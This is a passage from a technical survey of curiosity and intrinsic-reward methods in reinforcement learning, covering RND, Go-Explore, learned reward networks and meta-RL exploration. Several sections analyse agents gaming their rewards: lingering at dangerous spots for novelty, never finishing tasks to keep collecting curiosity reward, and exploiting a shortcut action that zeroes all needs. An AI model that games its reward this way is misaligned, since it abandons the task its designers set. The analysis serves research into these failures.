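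Scores have since risen greatly, mostly through methods that use novelty differently. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) compare their own method, Go-With-Uncertainty, with RND, two later curiosity-reward agents (MEME and BYOL-Hindsight), and Go-Explore, which archives the places it has reached and returns to them.

| Method | Mean score | Use of novelty |
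|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | Reward for the policy |
| MEME (2022) | 9,429 | Reward for the policy |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | About 14,500 | Reward for the policy |
| Go-Explore, no game-specific knowledge (2021) | 43,791 | Search |
| Go-With-Uncertainty (2026) | 196,312 | Search |

Go-With-Uncertainty runs many copies of the game, each played more or less at random. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the saved state of the surviving copy with the most points or, if there is a tie, the highest RND error. The search alone reached about 98,000 points. A second phase then used only the game's own reward to train a policy on the discovered routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards.

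The comparison isn't entirely fair. Both search methods jump back to saved states during exploration, which a real robot couldn't do, and Go-Explore explored a version of the game without randomness. The baseline scores come from the methods' original papers, and Mhammedi and Cohan read the BYOL-Hindsight figure off a graph. Still, these differences alone can't explain such a large gap. The search does depend on novelty, since it failed when Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using the RND error to choose the survivor. But the final policy never trained on a novelty reward, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a curiosity drive.

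*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents a learning-progress reward that works with large networks and makes headway on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), Lintunen and Machado claim the best results on ten hard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, for agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Their agent, Wayfarer, keeps exploration rewards separate from the part that chooses what to do, which is relevant to the conflict between exploring and finishing the task.

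### A reward that runs out

A curiosity reward should last until the agent has found what it needs, then fade. Burda and colleagues describe the RND rewards as stepping-stones to nearby new states, which the policy has to learn to reach before the rewards disappear. How long the rewards last depends partly on how fast the predictor network learns. When the team ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the policy on all of the data but gave the predictor only a fraction of the extra data, so that the reward would fade at the same rate. The mean score reached 10,070 with 1,024 copies, compared with 7,570 in a long run with 32.

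The clearest symptom is a curiosity reward close to zero when the agent has stopped finding new rooms but some remain unvisited. It is best to plot the reward before normalisation, because dividing by a running estimate that closely follows recent rewards can make a tiny reward look large enough. That division also turns small leftover errors into large incentives.

The score can mislead as well. When RND agents trained without task reward, the score rose for a while because picking up keys opened new rooms, then became unsteady because an agent has no reason to repeat an interaction it knows well. RND agents that did receive task reward developed a habit the paper calls "dancing with skulls". After collecting all the points they could get reliably, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and hopped on and off disappearing bridges. The curiosity reward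 had faded nearly everywhere else by then, and the researchers suggest that these moments still earned it because they are dangerous and hard to reach, and so stayed rare in the agents' experience.

The fading of the curiosity reward also affects whether a curiosity drive survives training. Once that reward is close to zero, only the task reward still shapes the policy. If exploring then lowers the task reward, further training will tend to remove it. An agent that explored a lot halfway through training may explore little by the time its developers freeze the weights.

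### Leaving a promising region

An agent can also abandon an area before it has finished exploring it. Suppose a junction leads to two long corridors, and stepping onto a square earns a reward of 1/√N on the Nth visit. The agent starts with the left corridor. After 400 visits, each square in the first stretch earns only 0.05, while the unvisited squares on the right would earn 1, so the agent learns to go right. Later, the first stretch on the right becomes just as familiar. The squares at the far end of the left corridor would still earn 1 each, but the agent no longer goes there.

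The reward function is adequate here, since an agent with accurate value estimates would go back to the left corridor. At a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifty steps away is worth about 0.61, and more new squares follow the first. But the network has trained for a long time on the other corridor and may have lost both its value estimate for the left one and the skill of getting through it. Random steps are unlikely to carry the agent fifty squares. In the training logs, the agent stops entering a room it used to reach regularly, although rooms beyond it remain undiscovered. Go-Explore and Go-With-Uncertainty avoid the problem by saving states on the frontier and restarting from them.

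In other cases, the agent passes over the most informative option because the reward favours something else. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The display responds to button presses with random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the rule behind them, so playing teaches it nothing. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

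Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises their count-based reward over 64 steps or more skips the inspection. The same is true of a reward for surprising observations at any discount below 1, and of empowerment. These results concern ideal policies, so better training wouldn't help, but a different reward can. The undiscounted total of information gained always ranks a strictly better explorer higher, provided that the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability. Designers can detect the failure only by testing what the agent has learned, because it can earn plenty of curiosity reward and still be unable to answer the question they wanted answered.

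### Looping through forgotten places

Curiosity training relies on two records of the past, and if either fails, the agent's path turns into small loops. The program that computes the reward uses one record to recognise familiar places. If a place is lost from that record, the agent is rewarded again for returning there. The policy needs its own record to steer towards unfamiliar places, and if that one is lost, the agent wanders back to places it has already visited.

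ICM's world model changes only through gradual training over many episodes, so within one episode an agent can return to a surprising corner several times and collect nearly the same reward each time. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) tests what happens when both records last. Its agent is a simulated camera drone that can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause. It trained in 800 scanned buildings for 110 million steps, with curiosity as the only reward.

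The reward comes from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the building, which the program assembles from the drone's own views as it flies:

1. The drone moves, and the program renders the view it would expect from the new position, based on everything seen so far.
2. It blurs and shrinks the expected and actual views, so that fine detail doesn't count as novelty, and measures the difference between them.
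3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the drone earns 0.5. Otherwise it receives a tiny penalty.
4. The program adds the new view to the reconstruction, so the same view won't earn the reward again.

The policy chooses each action from the camera images and actions so far, without access to the reconstruction. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it attends directly to recent frames while keeping a running summary of older ones. Building the reconstruction requires depth images and exact camera positions, but only during training. In the tests, the policy explored from ordinary colour images with no reward.

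The agent also had to cross stretches without reward, for instance when it had finished one wing of a building and had to fly back through it to reach another. To help it do so, the researchers replaced up to 20% of its actions with random ones for part of training, then reduced that share to zero. The trained agent looked for doorways, followed corridors and returned to junctions to take a branch it had missed.

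In 100 buildings kept out of training, the drone had seen 56.5% of the reachable surfaces after 256 steps. The best competitor, a map-building agent with a depth sensor, had seen 52.7%. After 1,024 steps the two were nearly equal, at 74.9% and 74.6%, while the best competitor without a depth sensor had seen only 68.9%. The curious agent's main advantages are that it explores faster and needs less equipment.

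The memory experiments give more evidence about loops. With ICM's reward, the agent spun in place or got stuck against walls and furniture, even with the same transformer policy. That comparison doesn't isolate memory, because ICM's world model also lacks the depth images and camera positions. A better test limited the reconstruction to the last 64 frames and changed nothing else. The agents then roamed only near where they were. Shortening the policy's own memory to 16 frames or fewer also made the agents explore less.

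So a designer who sees loops should check both records. If the curiosity reward jumps each time the agent returns to the same spot, the reward program is losing its record of that spot. If the reward stays low and the agent still circles, the policy's memory is the more likely cause. The reconstruction works only in buildings where nothing moves. The researchers hope that video-generating models will eventually replace it, but they found that one recent model produced an entirely different scene after the camera turned 360 degrees in place.

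### Exploring instead of finishing

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds, and the end of the episode may also cut off its curiosity reward. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated essay on a personal blog, argues that an agent maximising the combined reward can then do better by never finishing. A weighted curiosity reward of c per step that goes on forever is worth

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With c = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.02/0.01 = 2. If reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, an agent standing right next to the goal does better to turn around. It can also put the goal off. If it explores for T steps and then finishes, it collects

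2(1 − 0.99^T) + 0.99^T = 2 − 0.99^T.

| Steps before finishing | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.63 |
| 500 | 1.99 |
| Never finishes | 2.00 |

Every additional step of delay raises the total, so the agent never gains by stopping. Delaying by one step reduces the task reward from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 0.01, but adds a curiosity reward of 0.02. The break-even curiosity reward is therefore 0.01 per step. At a discount of 0.999 it falls to 0.001, because each step of delay reduces the task reward by less.

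A fading reward changes the result. If the agent earns 0.02/√N for the Nth step in the same place, it gets 0.020, 0.014 and 0.012 for the first three steps. The fourth earns exactly 0.01, which is what the agent loses by waiting a step, so from then on it gains nothing by staying. The reward only has to drop below that loss for the agent to do better by leaving. *Goal Hijacking* recommends fading rewards on the grounds that their sum is finite, but this is wrong for 1/√N, whose undiscounted sum grows without limit. The danger remains if the world is so large that there is always somewhere new to go, or if noise or forgetting keeps the reward high.

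It also matters whether the curiosity return carries over when an episode ends. If it does, an agent that finishes loses only the time it takes to get back to something new. If that takes k steps, during which the agent earns nothing, finishing now is worth 1 + 2 × 0.99^k, compared with 2 for staying, so finishing is better when k is 68 or less. This is another reason to use the non-episodic curiosity return, which Burda and colleagues chose for other reasons, but it doesn't hold when getting back takes longer.

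This argument rests on arithmetic, and there is less direct evidence that trained agents avoid finishing tasks. The Pong agent that prolonged its rallies comes closest, but it received no task reward, so it lost no reward by doing so. In training logs, the symptom would be longer episodes and fewer completed tasks while the curiosity reward holds steady, especially if the agent had already learned to reach the goal. Lowering β should then increase task completions again.

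*Goal Hijacking* offers two further remedies. The first is to limit how far the policy can drift from one trained without curiosity. This helps only if the other policy can already do part of the task, and curiosity rewards are most needed when it can't. The second is to learn separate values for the task reward and the curiosity reward. This won't solve the problem by itself, because an agent that acts on the sum of the two values faces the same choice as before.

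In Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado train one network on exploration rewards to produce skills, such as crossing from one part of the game to another. A second network chooses between these skills and ordinary actions. It learns from task reward alone, so exploration rewards give it no incentive to put off the goal. The skill rewards are also harder to exploit. Each reward is the change in a learned measure of the agent's position, so if the agent walks in a circle, the gains and losses cancel, apart from the effects of discounting and changes in the measure itself.

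## Learning the curiosity reward itself instead of designing it

In the methods described so far, a designer chooses the formula for novelty, its weight and how fast it fades, then trains an agent to see whether those choices work. A computer can automate this trial and error by training new agents on many different reward functions and keeping the function whose agents earn the most task reward. If that function rewards novelty, it is because agents that sought novelty did better at the task.

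### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the problem formally. It involves a learning agent A, a set R of reward functions the agent could use, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. For each candidate reward r, an inexperienced agent enters a randomly drawn environment, learns from r, and leaves behind a history h of everything that happened. The optimal reward is

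r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)],

where E is the average over environments and histories. Fitness here plays the part of the task reward.

Learning the reward puts one search inside another. In the inner search, the agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward r. The outer search compares candidate rewards by the fitness their agents achieve, and the agent never trains on that comparison. Because the set of candidates R includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward can't do worse than the copy. It is less obvious why it would ever do better, since the agent would then achieve higher fitness by training on something other than fitness.

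### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

The clearest example is in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans with a model learned from experience, but the model bases each prediction on the current observation and not on earlier ones, so it keeps predicting food where the bird has eaten before.

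The candidate rewards had the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an action it has just repeated and close to 1 for one it has long neglected. A lifetime was 10,000 steps, and the researchers averaged over 200 environments.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (neglected actions) | Worms eaten |
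|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird typically eats one worm and gets stuck. The best reward weights neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and it makes the bird sweep the corridors for as long as it lives. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked, and planned accordingly, wouldn't need the bonus for neglected actions.

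Designers sometimes add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Singh and colleagues point out that these couldn't help the bird. The best policy under its faulty model gets stuck, so a useful reward has to change which policy is best.

A short life can have the same effect as a poor model. In another experiment, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid gets food by opening a box and eating at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one penalizes a hungry agent by 0.05 at most steps but by only 0.01 when a box is half-open, so opening boxes is worthwhile even when they are empty. Agents with this reward practised on the empty boxes and were ready when the food came, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start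 learning then.

The box-opening reward therefore worked for 10,000 steps without any task reward. But the outer search could favour it only because food arrived later in every lifetime. If the boxes had stayed empty throughout, every candidate reward would have scored zero.

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the measure of neglect and the status of the boxes, and the search only set the numbers attached to them. The results show that a curiosity reward can lead to the best task performance, but not that a search would find such a reward without being given these inputs.

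### The comparison with evolution

Singh and his co-authors intended the outer search to model evolution, with reproductive success as fitness, and the inner search to model learning during an animal's life. The idea bears on an old dispute in psychology. Clark Hull's drive theory held that all behaviour either serves a bodily need such as hunger or has become rewarding through association with satisfying one. On this theory, a child explores because exploring has led to good things before.

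Singh and colleagues conclude from the evidence they review that evolution built curiosity in as a primary reward, one that is present from birth and doesn't depend on what the animal has learned. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn to associate exploring with other rewards. Rewards learned by association stop motivating behavior unless the association recurs, but the chance to explore remains rewarding. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to do so.

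They also argue that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Eating contributes to reproduction more directly than play does, but both are rewarding only because they helped ancestors reproduce. This is a convincing account of where rewards come from, but curiosity is still real for the animal, which can explore with no thought of offspring.

The simulations search through a list of rewards, with no mutation or inheritance, so they show that selection could favour curiosity but not that it did. The comparison between rewards also depends on the animal's limitations. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how its world works would do best to care only about its number of descendants. By that argument, better learners and planners should need less of a separate reward for exploring.

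### Learning a reward by gradient

An exhaustive search is feasible when a reward consists of a few numbers, but not when it is a neural network. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the list of candidates with a gradient, which estimates how a small change in the reward would alter the task reward the agent earns later. Their method uses three networks:

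- The policy, with weights θ, chooses an action from the current observation. It starts from random weights in every lifetime.
- The reward network, with weights η, reads the history of the lifetime so far, including states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. It produces one reward per step. It is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from step to step, and this memory continues across episodes.
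- The lifetime value function reads the same history and predicts how much task reward is still to come in the lifetime.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The program draws a task and a random policy.
2. The policy acts for a few steps, between 4 and 16 depending on the task, and the reward network scores them. An ordinary policy-gradient update changes θ to earn more of the learned reward. The policy doesn't train on the task reward at all.
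3. After five such updates, the program computes the gradient for the reward network, E[G × ∇_θ log π(a|s) × ∇_η θ], where G is the task return over the rest of the lifetime. It adjusts η accordingly and also updates the lifetime value function.
4. The lifetime continues from there. When it ends, the program discards the policy and keeps the reward network for the next one.

The last factor in the gradient, ∇_η θ, is the effect of the reward on the policy's weights. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ starts at 0. It goes right, and the reward network gives it a reward of η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves θ to 0.1 × η × 0.5 = 0.05η, so each extra unit of reward raises θ by 0.05. The agent then goes right again and receives a task reward of 1. If η started near 0, the three factors are 1, about 0.5 and 0.05. Their product,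 0.025, is positive, so the program raises the reward for going right. If the task reward had been −1, the program would have lowered the reward for going right.

A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. This is why the program stops after five and uses the lifetime value function to estimate the rest:

G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(history).

Without that estimate, an episode that loses points but reveals something useful for later would count as bad. Even with it, the outer discount of 0.99 per step limits the horizon. A task reward 100 steps away is weighted by 0.37 and one 500 steps away by less than 0.01, so the learned reward accounts for effects several short episodes ahead, but not to the end of a long life.

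### What the learned rewards encouraged

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each kind of task, running 64 lifetimes in parallel and updating the network 200,000 times. They then used each learned reward to train new agents.

In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four connected rooms and has to find an invisible goal. The goal stays in the same square for a lifetime of 200 episodes, then moves to a random square for the next lifetime. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, then to go straight there in every later episode. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward alone or with an added visit-count bonus. The count bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept encouraging exploration after the agent found the goal, which got in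 the way of going straight back to it.

Curiosity in this case depends on every lifetime having exactly one goal. Once the agent has found it, the remaining squares are still new but no longer worth visiting.

The next task, Random ABC, shows the same selectivity with objects. Three objects lie in a 5 × 5 room, and touching one ends the episode. Each lifetime has 50 episodes and new rewards, drawn between −1 and 1 for A, −0.5 and 0 for B, and 0 and 0.5 for C. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and back to A from the third on.

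Always choosing C yields 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 over the lifetime. Trying A once gives up 0.25 on average, because A is worth 0 on average. But the better of A and C is worth about 0.40 on average, so an agent that tries both and then keeps to the better one can expect about 19.3 over the lifetime. Information about B is useless because B can never beat C. A reward based on visit counts would still encourage a first visit to B, whereas the learned reward there was negative throughout.

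Key-Box adds a key that the agent must pick up before it can open any of three boxes, and it places everything at random in each episode. There are more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward didn't learn to open any box, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the researchers' best hand-designed exploration strategy. The learned reward had captured a rule that held in every lifetime, that the agent must get the key first.

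In the last task, lifetimes last 1,000 episodes, and objects A and C swap rewards every 250 episodes, so the object worth 1 becomes worth −1. Agents with the learned reward recovered from each swap faster than the others. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for the object the agent currently preferred turned negative, which made the agent's choices more random and easier to change. The network had evidently learned when the swaps occur. This is useful when changes come at regular intervals, but the experiment doesn't show how well the learned reward would work if a change came at an unexpected time.

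Performance dropped sharply when the reward network received only the current step instead of the history, as expected if the reward must track where the agent has been. Evaluating the reward over single episodes instead of the lifetime also reduced performance in every task except Empty Rooms, where finding the goal already helps within the episode.

These experiments are better evidence than the earlier searches that novelty-seeking can emerge, because the reward network's inputs included no measure of novelty, so it had to build its own record of visits. But the worlds are tiny, and the researchers tested each network on the same kind of lifetime it had trained on.

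### Giving the reward to a different agent

Since the reward network scores what happens rather than the agent's actions, it should also work for agents with different controls. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC by training new agents with both left-right and up-down controls reversed, agents with four additional diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. The old reward network helped all of them.

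For comparison, the researchers also tested methods that transfer policies instead of rewards. RL² trains a policy with memory over many lifetimes to explore in ways that increase task reward, and MAML trains a starting policy that adapts after a few updates. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward, and both policies performed well from the start because they had already learned to navigate. Both did poorly when the controls were reversed. The researchers didn't test them with the diagonal moves or the new learning algorithm because there is no obvious way to transfer an old policy to either.

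The comparison is a fair test of the narrow claim that rewards record what to achieve and policies record how. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments, because the room, the objects and the range of their values all stayed the same. The new agents also started from scratch, so they had no earlier behavior to unlearn, and the reward network ran throughout.

An earlier method for learning rewards, by Zheng and two colleagues, needed the gradient of the agent's policy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a reward update that doesn't need this gradient, so it works with any reinforcement learner.

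### Searching for curiosity programs

A network trained on pictures of a grid can't take a robot's joint angles as input. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, avoided this problem by searching for short programs that compute a curiosity reward. The programs' building blocks include neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups, and each adapts to whatever kind of observation the environment provides. Random network distillation and the inverse-model reward can both be written as programs of this kind.

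Limiting programs to seven operations and removing duplicates and useless programs left about 52,000 candidates. The search tried 26,000 of them, starting with those whose structure looked promising and stopping weak ones early. It took the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor. Only about 0.5% stood out from the rest.

The winning program, called FAST, was new to the researchers and used just five operations. It trains one network to predict the agent's latest action from the observation that follows it. It then compares the network's predictions for the old and new observations and rewards the agent when they differ a lot. The network gradually learns to imitate the policy, so the agent gets the most reward by moving between situations in which it tends to act differently. Thirteen of the 16 best programs were versions of this idea.

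A second search looked for a way to combine the curiosity reward i with the task reward r. It chose

[(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i),

where t is the agent's age and T its lifespan. With i = 0.1 and r = 1, the result is 0.1 at birth, 0.51 halfway through life and 0.92 at the end. The newborn agent ignores the task completely, and the old one nearly ignores novelty. This fits the authors' hypothesis that curiosity evolved to give animals useful experience early in life.

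Nearly all the programs that did well in the grid also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The researchers then ran the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The table gives the range of one standard deviation around each group's mean score.

| Rewards | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
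| Found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Designed by researchers | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The search matched human designers here but did not beat them, and that result rests on two runs per program. It is also weaker evidence for emergence than it may seem, because exploration was the target from the start. The main search scored programs by how many different squares the agent visited. Task reward was used only for the combining formula and in the later tests.

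### A searched reward meets a shortcut

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested both the usefulness and the weakness of searched rewards, with nearly all the tests fixed publicly in advance. The agent has four "needs", for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing things. Each need h starts an episode at 0.5, falls when the matching event occurs, and may grow back. The reward is the fall in the total drive,

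r = V(before) − V(after), with V = Σ w × h²,

where w is the weight of each need. The search had to set twelve numbers: a weight, a rate of relief and a rate of regrowth for each need.

An adaptive search and a random search each tried 120 rewards on two puzzle tasks with keys and doors. The adaptive search's three finalists all scored lower in fresh runs, as expected when picking the highest of many noisy scores. On a third task not used in the search, the adaptive search's winning reward still beat the task reward alone, a novelty bonus and the random search's winner. But only 4 of the 20 agents trained on it solved that task, compared with all 20 agents trained on an older reward that Metoyer had designed by hand around the key and the locked door.

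Metoyer then gave new agents an extra action that set all needs to zero at once. An agent that took it received the whole drive of 0.64 as reward without doing anything else. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents without any extra reward. The search that produced the reward had not included this action, so it did not select against rewards that the action could exploit. Any learned curiosity reward carries the same risk when it is moved into a new environment.

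### Where the curiosity sits

The outer search uses novelty purely as a means, keeping a reward for it only if agents that train on it earn more task reward. But the inner agent's learning algorithm treats the novelty reward like any other and has no access to the reason for it. Turner argued that whether novelty also becomes the agent's goal is a separate question.

Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, in *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, use this split to define a motivation as intrinsic if task rewards shape it across lifetimes but it doesn't depend on them within a lifetime. Their agent chooses among ten levers for 100 steps, and its decisions give equal weight to two components. One is a simple learner that starts each lifetime with no information about the levers' rewards. The other is a network trained over 500,000 lifetimes, which in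 the basic task receives only the agent's past lever choices as input, not the resulting rewards.

This network first spread the agent's choices over all the levers, then increasingly favoured the one it had been choosing. The agent earned 87.7 on average, compared with 72.9 for a standard exploration bonus and 59.9 for acting at random half the time. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper reports an error of ±25.9 on the 87.7 figure, which doesn't fit its significance tests. When rewards changed during the agent's life, it didn't always beat these baselines. If the levers stopped giving rewards, the network would receive no signal of this, so it would presumably still lead the agent to explore early in life and settle into habits later.

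In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, almost all of the curiosity is in the reward network rather than the policy. The policy has no memory, so the reward network keeps track of visited squares and gives rewards that change the policy's weights to send the agent somewhere new. Freezing the policy halfway through the search for the goal would probably leave the agent heading for squares that had recently earned reward. If the task reward were removed but the reward network stayed on, the network might keep rewarding visits to new squares until none were left, because its input would resemble that from a lifetime in which the agent hasn't found the goal yet. Zheng and colleagues tested neither case.

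## Getting exploration from task reward alone

In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a learned reward network led a policy without memory to visit new squares. A policy with its own memory can explore without a reward network. If it trains on many tasks using only task reward, it can learn to search an unfamiliar maze, remember where the goal was and go straight there afterwards.

### How task reward can teach an agent to search

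Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. The standard method is RL², which Zheng and colleagues used for comparison. Its network receives the latest observation, the agent's previous action and the resulting reward. The network's memory carries over between episodes until the task changes, so the agent can adapt without changing its weights.

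Suppose the goal in a maze moves at the start of each lifetime and then stays put for ten episodes. An agent that spends the first episode ruling out half the maze may get no reward in that episode, but it will get more in the next nine, just as trying the unknown lever was worthwhile when enough pulls remained. Training credits the search with those later rewards, so the agent becomes more likely to search in similar ways.

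This follows from ordinary reinforcement-learning theory. An agent that can't observe which task it is in needs a policy that depends on its history, and the best such policy gathers information whenever doing so raises the total reward. Whether training finds that policy depends on the tasks and the training method.

### Three proposed conditions

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent trained purely to maximise task reward will explore under three conditions:

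1. Tasks repeat, so that what the agent learns early is useful later.
2. The agent remembers earlier episodes.
3. Training credits an action for rewards in later episodes.

They tested this with two kinds of task. One was a bandit with three arms (levers), each of which gave a reward with its own fixed probability. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes that end the episode. The agent couldn't see the map, and it earned a reward of 1/t if it reached the goal after t steps. After each episode the program switched to a new task with probability 1/n, so the agent faced each task for n episodes on average.

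The agent's value function was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model already trained on text, with a small set of extra weights added for this task. It took the recent actions, observations and rewards as input, in the form of tokens, and estimated the value of each action. The agent chose the action with the highest estimate. Training moved each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A separate discount, normally 0.9, applied between episodes, so a reward ten episodes away still had a weight of 0.35.

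In the table, 0 is the average score of a random agent and 1 is that of an oracle. Each row changes one setting of the full setup.

| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full setup: 30 repeats, 1,024 tokens, episode discount 0.9 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 repeats | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 repeats | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 repeat | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
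| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | No result |
| Episode discount 0 | No appreciable loss | 0.408 |

With 30 repeats, the bandit agent beat the 0.614 scored by Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. Rentschler and Roberts find this unsurprising because Thompson sampling is meant for very long runs, and other strategies can do better in short ones.

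The first two conditions hold, though partly as a matter of logic. An episode of the bandit is in effect one pull, so with one repeat the agent never sees the same arms twice, and no strategy could beat chance. At intermediate numbers of repeats, the falling scores don't show how much less the agents explored, because shorter tasks leave less time to use a discovery. Even a perfect explorer would score lower with fewer repeats, and Thompson sampling's score fell to 0.339 with 10 repeats and 0.092 with 3.

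Memory has a clearer effect. The bandit agent's performance collapsed only when its memory shrank from 64 tokens to 32, while the Frozen Lake agent, which has longer episodes, lost most of its advantage at 256. More memory didn't always help; the bandit agent did at least as well with 256 tokens as with 1,024. *METTA* (2026) also supports the need for enough memory, using a newer agent built around long memory. In a maze task, this agent covered the most ground of those compared and retraced its steps the least, whereas an older transformer agent tended to repeat similar explorations.

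### Exploring with no credit for later

The third condition proved unnecessary in the bandit task. With an episode discount of 0, training gave an action no credit for anything that happened after the current pull, so information had no value to the agent. The agent still behaved as if it were exploring, and its score hardly changed.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate. It draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's distribution.

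Suppose every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Arm A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls, and arm B has failed on its only pull. The estimated rates are 7/12, or 0.58, for A and 1/3 for B. An agent that always follows the higher estimate pulls A. Thompson sampling pulls B about 19% of the time, because one failure is weak evidence about B and the rate it draws for B is sometimes higher than the one it draws for A. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and its choices vary less.

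A neural network trained to predict rewards normally learns the average, so its estimates would not vary in the way Thompson sampling requires. The paper suggests that a transformer's estimates do vary with the details of its long and messy context, much as if it were drawing them from a distribution. Always picking the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. In support, the paper reports many runs of the same bandit with different random histories in the agent's memory. The agent's choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform as it gained experience.

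That pattern fits their account, but it would also appear if the estimates were merely noisy. In real Thompson sampling, the spread of the draws matches the agent's uncertainty about each arm, and the experiment didn't measure whether it did here. Part of the score also has a simpler explanation. An untried arm has an estimated payout rate of 1/2, which drops to 1/3 if the agent pulls it and gets nothing. An agent that just follows its best estimate will then try another arm, so it can learn about several arms without randomness or any interest in information. A comparison with an agent that follows exact averages would show how much pseudo-Thompson sampling adds.

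Related theory makes Rentschler and Roberts's proposal more plausible. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies transformers that learn to predict the best action from a history of play. Such a network's output can represent the probability that each action is best, and choosing an action at random with those probabilities is Thompson sampling. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that a transformer can approximate Thompson sampling in one class of bandits. But Rentschler and Roberts's agent predicts rewards and takes the action with the highest prediction, so neither result applies directly. They say they haven't established the mechanism theoretically.

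If this is right, the agent explores without seeking information, even as a means to reward. A Thompson sampler picks the action that would be best if a hypothesis drawn from its beliefs were true. It never estimates what it might learn, so its exploration is a by-product of its uncertainty.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) describes another way to get exploration without a bonus. The agent receives no rewards and tries to reach the same fixed goal on every attempt. Directed exploration appears and later fades without a schedule. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the agent's compressed description of the environment, which acts as an implicit reward. This implicit reward favours exploring until the agent has reached the goal, and exploiting what it knows after that. The exploration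 depends heavily on where the goal is. In the 2024 paper, an agent given an impossible goal in a maze headed for it, got stuck and left a fair number of places unvisited.

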